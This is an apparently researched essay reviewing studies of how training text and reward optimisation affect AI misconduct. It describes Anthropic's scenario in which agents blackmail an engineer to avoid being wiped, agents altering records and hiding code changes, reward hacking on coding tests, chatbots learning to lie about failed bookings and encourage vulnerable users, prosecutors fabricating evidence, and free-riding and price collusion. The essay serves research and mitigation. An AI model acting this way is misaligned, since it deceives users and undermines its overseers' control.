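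Post-training narrowed these differences but did not remove them. The gap on covered questions between the two models that got their documents at the very end fell from 73 points to 31. Post-training also cut the advantage of removing text about AI, compared with training on ordinary web text, from 14 points to 4.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AI throughout its training made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Only documents added late in training left a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Post-training also made the models trained on documents about aligned AI behave somewhat worse. The researchers think this is because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with refusing dangerous or abusive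 requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking.

The team also tried public-domain fiction rewritten to include a virtuous AI, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it had much less effect than plain documents about specific dilemmas. The aligned documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, which can also arise from reward hacking in realistic training.

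The test measured something between describing a value and acting on it, because a model that picks option A is predicting what an AI assistant would do and has nothing to gain from either choice. The team trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The most important open question was therefore whether the effect would persist through the kind of training large developers now use.

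### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. One version trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. A third version trained on neither set. All three then got reasoning training, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

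On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version trained on the aligned documents did best and the one trained on the misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between versions were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned option far more often than the small models had.

The chat tests covered deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and several other kinds of misconduct. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on all but two tests. The aligned version did better in a blackmail scenario, while the misaligned version did better in a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In every chat test, both scored at least as well as the version trained without extra documents. OpenAI suggests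 that training on documents about alignment at all may matter more than whether the AI in them chooses the aligned option.

In the last set of tests, the models worked as agents. In some tasks they could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and others were programming problems they could pass only by cheating. The aligned version did best on two tasks, involving collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one that involved checking a long document. On average, the three versions did not differ significantly.

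This is evidence against any simple claim that stories about evil AI produce evil AI. But it comes from one model and one kind of document, which the researchers inserted at a single point in training. They acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that inserting the documents during pretraining might have a stronger effect. They also didn't check whether the models had recognised that they were being tested.

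Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as the reinforcement learning went on, even though it rewarded only correct answers. So training for success doesn't automatically make a model behave worse. However, the kettle argument is about other kinds of tasks.

### The blackmail tests and the blame on fiction

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which an AI agent could save itself by blackmailing someone. In one version, the agent's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It reads a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair. The agent is told only to read the emails and respond appropriately. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that, in tests of 16 models, models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases when they had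 no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), a summary of its later work on the problem, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, considers three explanations. The training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, or training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect. The third possibility is that the safety training left a gap, because it consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly ever showed the model acting as an agent. When acting as an agent, the model would then fall back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. The researchers favour this last explanation and think those expectations most likely came from science fiction.

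In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. The difference fits the idea that safety training had shaped one particular character and not others. The researchers also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well. Misconduct in the tests fell significantly, even though none of the stories was about blackmail or resembled the tests.

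Reinforcement learning also slightly reduced misconduct in a smaller Claude model, although the first two explanations would lead us to expect an increase. But this training targeted harmlessness, so the result is a reasonable check on whether training in good conduct had backfired, but a poor check on whether training in other skills had led to misconduct.

None of this shows that the model learned blackmail from science fiction. Stories about kind AIs could lower the blackmail rate whether the model had learned it from films about rogue computers or from crime novels about people. The source matters because the model would have picked up a stereotype about machines from the films, but an ordinary human flaw from the novels. A direct test would be to remove the science fiction before pretraining and check whether the model still resorted to blackmail. Tice and colleagues came closest to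 this with their filtered model, which had a clear advantage before post-training but only a small one afterwards.

### What reduced the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues tried the most obvious remedy, training on scenarios like those in the tests. They collected about 10,000 examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced such a scenario and didn't misbehave. Training on them lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent.

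The researchers then had the model produce new answers under instructions to think about ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training on the answers. In these answers, the model explained why it would not misbehave. Training on them reduced the rate to 3 per cent, and using about three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1 per cent.

A different set of examples did as well with only 3 million tokens. In these, the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, for instance to someone who could reach a reasonable goal by getting round the rules. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. The technical account gives the resulting rate as zero in one place and implies about 1 per cent in another. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, so nearly all the benefit came from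 the quality of the advice.

The persona account would explain this well. Many characters would decline to blackmail Kyle, including one who is merely timid or who hasn't noticed the opportunity. A careful explanation of why blackmail would be wrong is much stronger evidence of good character. The researchers also report the reverse of inoculation prompting. Good answers reduced misconduct more when the training examples opened with an instruction to be ruthless. A character who behaves well even when told not to is very likely decent.

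The remaining remedy changed the model's expectations before it was trained as an assistant. The researchers trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures are for blackmail alone, so they can't be compared with the 22 per cent average. Fiction helped here, though it had done little in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's stories described the AI's reasons and feelings, and the company's models were more capable, but the researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

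Some press reports confused these methods. The Next Web (2026) described a dataset in which fictional AI characters face the same kinds of situations where they are cornered as in the test, and choose differently. This description combines two Anthropic training datasets, one of scenarios like the test and another of fictional stories, many of which were about ordinary difficult conversations with users.

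The Next Web also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the test, as does Anthropic's own page. But according to the technical account, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on scenarios similar to the test, so their scores of zero are weak evidence of good character. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on scenarios like the test.

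The researchers therefore also used a broader automated assessment that covers many kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios like those in the narrower test did not improve results on this assessment, and the model trained on giving advice did best overall. They then put four versions of a small Claude model through more reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout the training.

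The models still gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believed. They had learned a description of Claude's character more completely than they had adopted the character themselves. In follow-up work on simulated deployments, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript, so misconduct by AI agents extends well beyond the blackmail scenario.

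### How far inherited dispositions survive

Later training doesn't erase all the effects of the training text. After identical post-training, Tice and colleagues' models still differed by up to about 30 percentage points in how often they made the misaligned choice. The two companies' results conflict on what determines whether a disposition lasts.

As agents, OpenAI's models behaved much the same whichever documents they were trained on, even though they had no safety training. If a model falls back on its training text wherever safety training leaves a gap, these models should have done so more than any others. A shortage of documents can't easily explain the result, because Anthropic reduced misconduct with 14 million tokens of stories, while 340 million tokens made no clear difference to OpenAI's agents.

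The content might explain the difference, since Anthropic's material described a particular character and gave its reasons. The later training might also matter. OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, whereas Anthropic tested its documents after a small amount of ordinary chat training, or after reinforcement learning that itself rewarded harmlessness. An advantage that lasts through more training in good conduct might be lost during training in something else. Neither company varied these factors one at a time.

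These experiments are also limited evidence about human values, because the added documents were about AIs and other models wrote most of them. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is more relevant to dispositions that a model picks up from what people write about each other. In that comparison, prejudice against a dialect persisted through the later training. A decent habit might also persist, but only if the later training doesn't reward breaking it.

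None of the models in these studies earned a higher score by harming someone. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks encourage it. They think developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the character they want the model to have.

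## What happened when models were trained to win

The kettle agent is a made-up example, but researchers have trained real models to win points, customers, votes, thumbs-up ratings and criminal convictions, and checked how they behaved. Harmful behaviour usually increased, though by very different amounts. The harmful behaviour did not always help the model win.

The remedy for a model's dishonesty depends partly on whether the dishonesty helps the company behind it. If false labels sell more kettles, an honest firm has to give up some sales. But if a model gets top programming scores by tampering with the tests, even the company that trained it doesn't get what it wanted, and a better scoring method would benefit everyone.

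### Ruthlessness in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player reads each scene and picks an action from a list. Labels record how many points each action earns, whether it involves wrongs such as deception, theft or killing, how much it hurts other characters, and how much power it gives the player. This lets researchers measure success and misconduct separately. Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise points became more ruthless.

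In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the ten test games that covered the most kinds of misconduct. An agent that chose at random earned 12.0 points on average. An agent trained to maximise points earned 29.7 but committed 62 per cent more ethical violations. Some of that increase may come from longer games, because the count covers a whole playthrough and an agent that survives longer has more chances to commit violations.

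The agent estimates how many points it can expect from taking action *a* in scene *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), and prefers actions with high estimates. Pan and colleagues had also designed a version with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the estimate during training whenever a separate model rates the action as harmful:

$$Q'(s,a)=\begin{cases}Q(s,a)-\lambda & \text{if the action looks harmful}\\ Q(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

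If stealing a key promises 12 points and asking for it promises 11, a penalty of *λ* = 2 is enough to make the agent ask. In the rerun, the agent with a conscience earned 27.7 points and committed only 6 per cent more violations than random play. It lost about 11 per cent of the points that training had gained over random play but avoided about 91 per cent of the violations that training had added, so most of those violations had been unnecessary for winning.

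Adding the ethics after training lowered the score much more than applying a penalty during training. Mujtaba and colleagues left the trained agent unchanged and gave its preferences and an ethical classifier's equal weight during play. Violations fell to the random level, but the score fell to 15.6. The difference may arise because an agent penalized during training has time to learn other ways to score.

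These results are mostly of historical interest for language models. The agent that learned the games was a small network built for such tasks. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B, a 2023 language model, without training it on the games. It did barely better than random choice, with 12.8 points and 4 per cent more violations.

### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters, under the kind of pressure the kettle agent faces. In the sales task, the model turned an Amazon description of an electronic product into a sales pitch. In the election task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post designed to get likes. The instructions for every task required the model to stay faithful to the source.

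GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, drawn from a collection that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages based on the same source, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model that wrote the messages in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose and discards the other. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments.

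Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test messages that GPT-4o flagged as harmful.

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
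| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models. In the two exceptions, Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 14.7 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and by 28.9 per cent with text feedback.

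The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Its misrepresentation in sales rose by 57.1 per cent with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15.

The abstract, which El and Zou kept for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also wrongly pairs figures from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are Llama's, but the sales increase came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent, while the rise in deceptive marketing came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 per cent with Qwen's increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism. Qwen's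 own gain with the method that produced those increases was 2.4 per cent. The social media figures all come from one model and one method.

The gains are measured in win rate. After training, Llama's pitches won 56.3 per cent of contests against the untrained model's, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the pitches were equally good. Total sales could not have risen, because every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products on offer.

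The 14.0 per cent rise is also fragile, because it comes entirely from one of the three rounds in which GPT-4o judged the pitches. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 2.54 per cent of them both before and after training.

### What counted as harm

To detect disinformation, GPT-4o checked for numbers that were not in the source. One post about a bombing in Quetta gave 80 deaths where the news article reported at least 78. This test catches invented statistics, but it misses false statements without numbers and would flag a correct figure the model had learned elsewhere. To detect populism, GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back". El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and divides people, but many voters would not consider it harmful.

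The judge, GPT-4o, was reasonably accurate by El and Zou's own standards: its labels matched theirs on 88 of the 100 examples they labelled by hand. Their clearest example of misrepresentation is a pitch for a watch case that praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience of demographic profiles (for example, a low-income 27-year-old man living in a city) instead of characters with biographies. The trained models again won more often than the untrained ones, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populism and misrepresentation increased in every case, while election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The effect of training for approval on honesty therefore varied, even with the same models and tasks.

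### Did the harm win customers?

El and Zou's sales figures give little support for the idea, suggested by the title Moloch's Bargain, that the models succeeded by giving up good conduct. After training with text feedback, Llama produced 0.32 more misleading pitches per hundred than before. Even if every one of those turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would explain only 0.32 points of its 5.93-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, disinformation could explain more of the gain, at most 3.13 of 7.51 points by the same calculation.

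The other results also fit poorly with a simple trade of honesty for success. Qwen's largest relative increase in misleading sales pitches came with almost no gain in win rate (0.08 points), while Llama did better on the social media task as its disinformation fell. GPT-4o may have missed subtler exaggerations that helped, such as a vague mention of "high-quality materials". But much of the measured harm looks like a by-product of training for appeal. A model that learns to write more vivid descriptions may sometimes invent a detail, and the score did not penalize this because the audience judged the messages and not the products.

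El and Zou compared the trained models with their untrained versions. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from further training of any kind.

People also compared sales pitches from one Llama model before and after the training. For 49 products, they saw a pitch from each version and said which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the result in the simulation with GPT-4o-mini.

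The human test does not show that misleading pitches sell better. At the rate GPT-4o measured, only about one of the 49 pitches from the trained model would have been misleading. Participants did not spend money or receive a product, so the test could not measure whether buyers were disappointed, and it did not cover elections or social media. El and Zou's statistical test also overstates how certain the result is, because it treats the 925 choices as independent although each of the 38 participants made about 24 of them.

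### Learning which users to manipulate

Companies can also train chatbots directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process with the new version.

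In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. They rated it well if it encouraged them, so it learned to do that. In the remaining settings, the model learned to push undecided users towards harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, though nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

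Not every user would reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Even when these were 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. The small number offered no protection, because the model could change its answers to susceptible users without losing any approval from the others. (The reweighting formula gives the same result.)

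A developer could easily miss this, because standard tests often showed no increase in flattery or toxic language after the training. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, the models did better on those tests but hardly behaved better towards susceptible users.

The false booking earns a good score because the traveller rates the model before finding out at the airport that there is no ticket. A rating collected after the trip would penalise the lie. The therapy case is harder to fix by delaying the rating, because a man who wants permission to start drinking again may still be grateful a week later. The company may then have a loyal customer, even though he and his family are harmed.

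The experiment shows what happens if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would, because the researchers built that tendency into the simulation. They call their setting with undecided users unrealistic.

### Inventing evidence for a jury

The most recent of these experiments found a much larger increase in dishonesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to argue as prosecutors in trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so researchers can check whether a claim has any basis. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

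Before training, the smaller model raised a stubborn juror's probability from an initial 10 per cent by 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it raised the probability by 86 points. Over the same training, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. One came in the 1804 case of Francis Smith, who was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith, where people had been talking about a ghost for weeks. The model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

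The models also used coercive language, such as urging the juror to "update your belief". The smaller model fabricated something in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73 per cent after training against a neutral juror, who was easier to convince. Both models also fabricated more when advertising houses or giving nutrition advice, although they had trained only on trials.

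The effect was much stronger than in Moloch's Bargain, perhaps because El and Zou's models made a single pass over about a thousand examples, while Wei and colleagues' models kept practising on their own arguments as these improved. Convincing a stubborn juror may also give a model more opportunity to invent evidence than writing the better of two descriptions of a watch case. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time.

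Here the harmful tactics do seem to have helped the model win. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials and adjusted for the strength of each case, the model and its instructions. False information, misrepresentation and coercion were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, but some honest tactics, including logical appeals, also went with higher belief. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was honest, so the model could use whichever tactics worked and were easiest to find. These are correlations, and the trials in which a model fabricated information might have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed.

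Fabrication is not always lying, because a model may also accept its invented claims as true. When the researchers asked the models whether their invented claims were true, versions with more training accepted more of them. They also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than outside one. Williams and colleagues saw something similar in their models' written reasoning, which nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Training for success may therefore damage a model's judgement as well as its honesty, and a developer can't rely on such a model to report whether it has misled anyone.

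### Training that did not increase lying

Training in favour of a company doesn't always make a model lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service agents in cases where the company owed a customer something, such as a refund to a card. A neutral question first established that the model knew this. Its instructions then gave it a business reason to keep the money, without telling it to lie, and a judge counted its false claims.

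The researchers also trained several open models on conversations from this test. No reward that favoured the company raised the rate of lying by more than chance could explain. Training on conversations graded for successful deception didn't make lies more frequent under the business incentive either. It did make the lies that remained more successful in conversations without that incentive, a change that counting lies alone would not show. Fewer customers noticed the lies, and the company more often kept what it owed.

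The training runs were small, so they could have missed a modest increase. They trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, but El and Zou did the same and found changes, so this can't fully explain the result. The result is a good reason not to assume that every commercial reward makes a model dishonest, but it isn't strong evidence that such rewards are safe.

### Cheating on the test itself

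In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned reward hacking in coding tasks from the company's production training then also misbehaved in other settings, an example of emergent misalignment. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a wider pattern in which a local shortcut can turn into a general habit of pursuing whatever an evaluator will reward.

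This harm came from a badly designed score, which rewarded code that only appeared to work when Anthropic wanted code that did work. But it also suggests that the damage can spread beyond the task where a model learned to exploit the score. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model the cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the spread.

### What it costs to remove the harm

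Removing a harmful behavior should sacrifice little performance when the developer gains nothing from that behavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this with tasks that contain a deliberate loophole, which lets researchers measure cheating and real success separately. Penalizing detected cheating reduced cheating to below 20 per cent while real performance continued to improve. Inoculation prompting worked faster and nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the prompt's permission to cheat, but it set back real performance early in training, and the models only partly recovered.

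Another successful remedy was to remove cheating from the examples that the model learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout the later training, although the reward could still be exploited, and the model's real score reached about 0.78. All these remedies require a way to recognise cheating, which is easier in a puzzle with a known answer than in a sales pitch.

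Wei and colleagues faced a harder problem, because fabrication and coercion seemed to win convictions. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misconduct that appeared in a trial:

$$r=\text{increase in the probability of conviction}+0.1\times\text{format score}-0.3\times\text{kinds of misconduct}$$

Against the stubborn juror, the probability can rise by at most 0.9, so the penalty for three kinds of misconduct cancels out the reward for even complete success. After 200 steps, the penalty had reduced the average number of kinds of misconduct by about 56 per cent in both models. The models' effect on the juror still grew by 26 to 27 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent in the smaller model and 132 per cent in the larger one after training on persuasion alone.

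The best combination started with examples of honest persuasion from GPT-5.4-mini and then applied the penalty. Misconduct fell by 72 per cent in the smaller model and 61 per cent in the larger, while persuasiveness rose by 31 and 49 per cent. The examples therefore recovered some of the persuasiveness lost to the penalty, especially in the larger model, but a firm under pressure to win would still have a reason to leave the penalty out.

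The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts. This may be partly because it applies only once per trial to each kind of misconduct, so a second fabricated claim adds no further penalty. The same model determined when the penalty applied and measured the improvement, so some of the apparent gain in honesty could come from misconduct that the model misses.

Teaching the models what was wrong did much less. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions reduced misconduct at first, as did training on honest examples, but the models soon returned to those tactics when they were rewarded only for persuasion. They sometimes noted in their private reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, then used it anyway. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabricated evidence, and they became almost perfect at it but committed about as much misconduct as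 before.

Honest examples gave little lasting protection in the trials, but removing cheating from the examples worked well in *Countdown-Code*. The difference may depend on how easily a model finds the harmful strategy by itself. A model that has not seen anyone use a particular loophole in a scoring program may never find it. But many books and transcripts show prosecutors overstating the evidence, and Wei and colleagues' models were already inventing about one claim per trial before the training began.

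Developers can also discard bad conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful, and this often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The model was still rewarded for avoiding bad ratings, and GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this subtler method as harmful.

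Choosing what to reward can work better than removing the worst examples. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the researchers generated several answers to each request and trained the model on the most honest one. This significantly reduced lying, even when there was a business reason to lie. The method required records of what each customer was owed. A shop has such records for refunds, but a chatbot therapist has no similar record of what would be good for a patient.

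## How models behave when their success conflicts with the interests of others

The models in those experiments changed because researchers kept rewarding them for winning. Most companies that use an AI agent don't train it this way. They take a finished model, give it a written goal, and set it to work among suppliers, customers and competitors.

If the agent then cheats someone, there are at least three possible explanations. It may be imitating human competitors, since its training text includes many merchants who bluff and fix prices. It may be obeying its instructions, if they tell it to win by any means. Or its training may have made it inclined to put success ahead of other people, which would show even under mild instructions. The difference matters because a shop owner can rewrite the instructions in a minute but can't easily retrain the model.

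Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If a model behaves differently after a change of wording, the wording is the cause, but if two models respond differently to the same wording, the cause is probably how their developers trained them. Imitation is harder to isolate because human traders have already tried almost everything an agent might come up with.

### Keeping or sharing points

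Economists study this kind of conflict with the public goods game. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a version with four players, who each start with 100 points. Each player either keeps all their points or puts them all into a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four.

If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 400 to 800 points and each player ends with 200. If nobody does, they each keep 100. If three contribute and the fourth doesn't, the pot grows from 300 to 600. The contributors then end with 150 each, while the fourth player, called a free-rider, has 250. In general, a player *i* who starts with *e* points and contributes *c*ᵢ ends with

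$$\pi_i=e-c_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j,$$

where *N* is the number of players and *α* is the factor by which the pot grows. Here *α*/*N* is 2/4, so each point a player contributes brings back only half a point. Contributing always costs a player 50 points and always gives each of the other three 50.

Free-riding harms the contributors as well as failing to help them. Without the fourth player, the three contributors would have split the 600 points and received 200 each, so the free-rider's extra 150 points come out of their shares.

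Li and Shirado also used a prisoner's dilemma to compare models from four developers with the same developers' reasoning models. In this game, each of two players can give away 100 points, and the other receives double. The instructions gave the rules and described good strategies, trust and future interaction as uncertain, but didn't ask the models to win. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

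| Models, without and with reasoning | Public goods, without | Public goods, with | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the same with extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

The reasoning version cooperated less than the version without reasoning in every comparison, but the difference was small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning. In a game where it only had to decide how much to give a partner who had no points, however, DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half of its own. A model's generosity in one game therefore does not reliably predict its generosity in another.

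GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its thinking. With 15 steps of reasoning, it contributed only 33 per cent of the time. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o wrote for itself was to ensure its self-interest, which the instructions had never mentioned.

The models were not told to win, so they were not obeying an order to do so. The result also shows that a model can become less cooperative without new training. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to be generous at first, and that methods for making models reason come partly from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The link to poker is speculative. A simpler possibility is that a model analysing these games imitates economics textbooks, in which a self-interested player keeps the points.

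People may do something similar. In a 2012 study by Rand and colleagues, participants who decided faster contributed more, although researchers still argue about why.

Free-riding lowered groups' earnings over ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more, but cooperation in groups with two of each still ended below 50 per cent. A company that compared agents only within mixed groups would pick o1, and would earn less if it then replaced all its agents with o1.

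### When models share as much as people do

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a 15-round game. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and tokens put into the pot were multiplied by 1.6. Every round, each copy chose between a group with no sanctions and a group whose members got another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from another member.

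In an earlier study by Gürerk and colleagues, human players contributed an average of 18.3 of their 20 tokens under similar rules. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7, though the difference is too small to mean much. The Llama agents relied far more on rewards than people did, punishing about once for every 17 rewards, whereas people punished each other about five times for every three. GPT-4o contributed less, at 13.7 tokens, but almost never punished anyone. None of the four models without reasoning ever contributed five tokens or less, which the researchers classed as free-riding.

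The researchers did not suggest a goal to the agents, so obedience does not readily explain either this cooperation or o1's free-riding. Imitation of people could explain the size of Llama's contributions, but not its reluctance to punish, which looks more like the habit of an assistant trained to be agreeable.

The reasoning models did worse again. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69 per cent of its decisions. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, which doesn't fit the idea that reasoning makes models selfish: it gave 9.3 tokens with little reasoning, 11.1 with a medium amount and 12.6 with the most. The agents that reasoned most still earned only about 37 tokens a round, when they could have had 40 by contributing nothing and neither rewarding nor punishing each other. They punished nearly as often as they rewarded, and each punishment destroys one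 of the punisher's tokens and three of the victim's.

These models are now old. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) covers Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and its results are more encouraging. These reasoning models took more account of the other player's strategy than models without reasoning did, which seems closer to reciprocity than to free-riding. In a harmony game, where cooperating gives the highest payoff whatever the other player does, only the reasoning models cooperated every time. Some of the older results may therefore reflect a model's misunderstanding of the payoffs more than greed or kindness.

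Taking from a shared resource is a harder test than giving to a pot, because small mistakes build up and can do as much damage as greed. In an invented example, five boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month until the lake is full again. If each boat takes 10 tonnes a month, the fish never run out. If each takes 12, they leave 40 tonnes in the first month, which grow to 80, and 20 in the second, which grow to 40. In the third month they empty the lake. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models in a 2024 simulation called GovSim consistently used up shared resources "despite good intentions".

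### Prices between competing models

Sellers who compete repeatedly can sustain high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents would do this. Two agents competed for 300 rounds, each setting the price for one firm. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't send each other messages, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a computer program.

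In the study's standard market, a firm that charges *p*ᵢ sells

$$q_i=100\times\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}$$

units, each of which costs it $1 to supply. The 1 at the end of the denominator represents customers who buy nothing.

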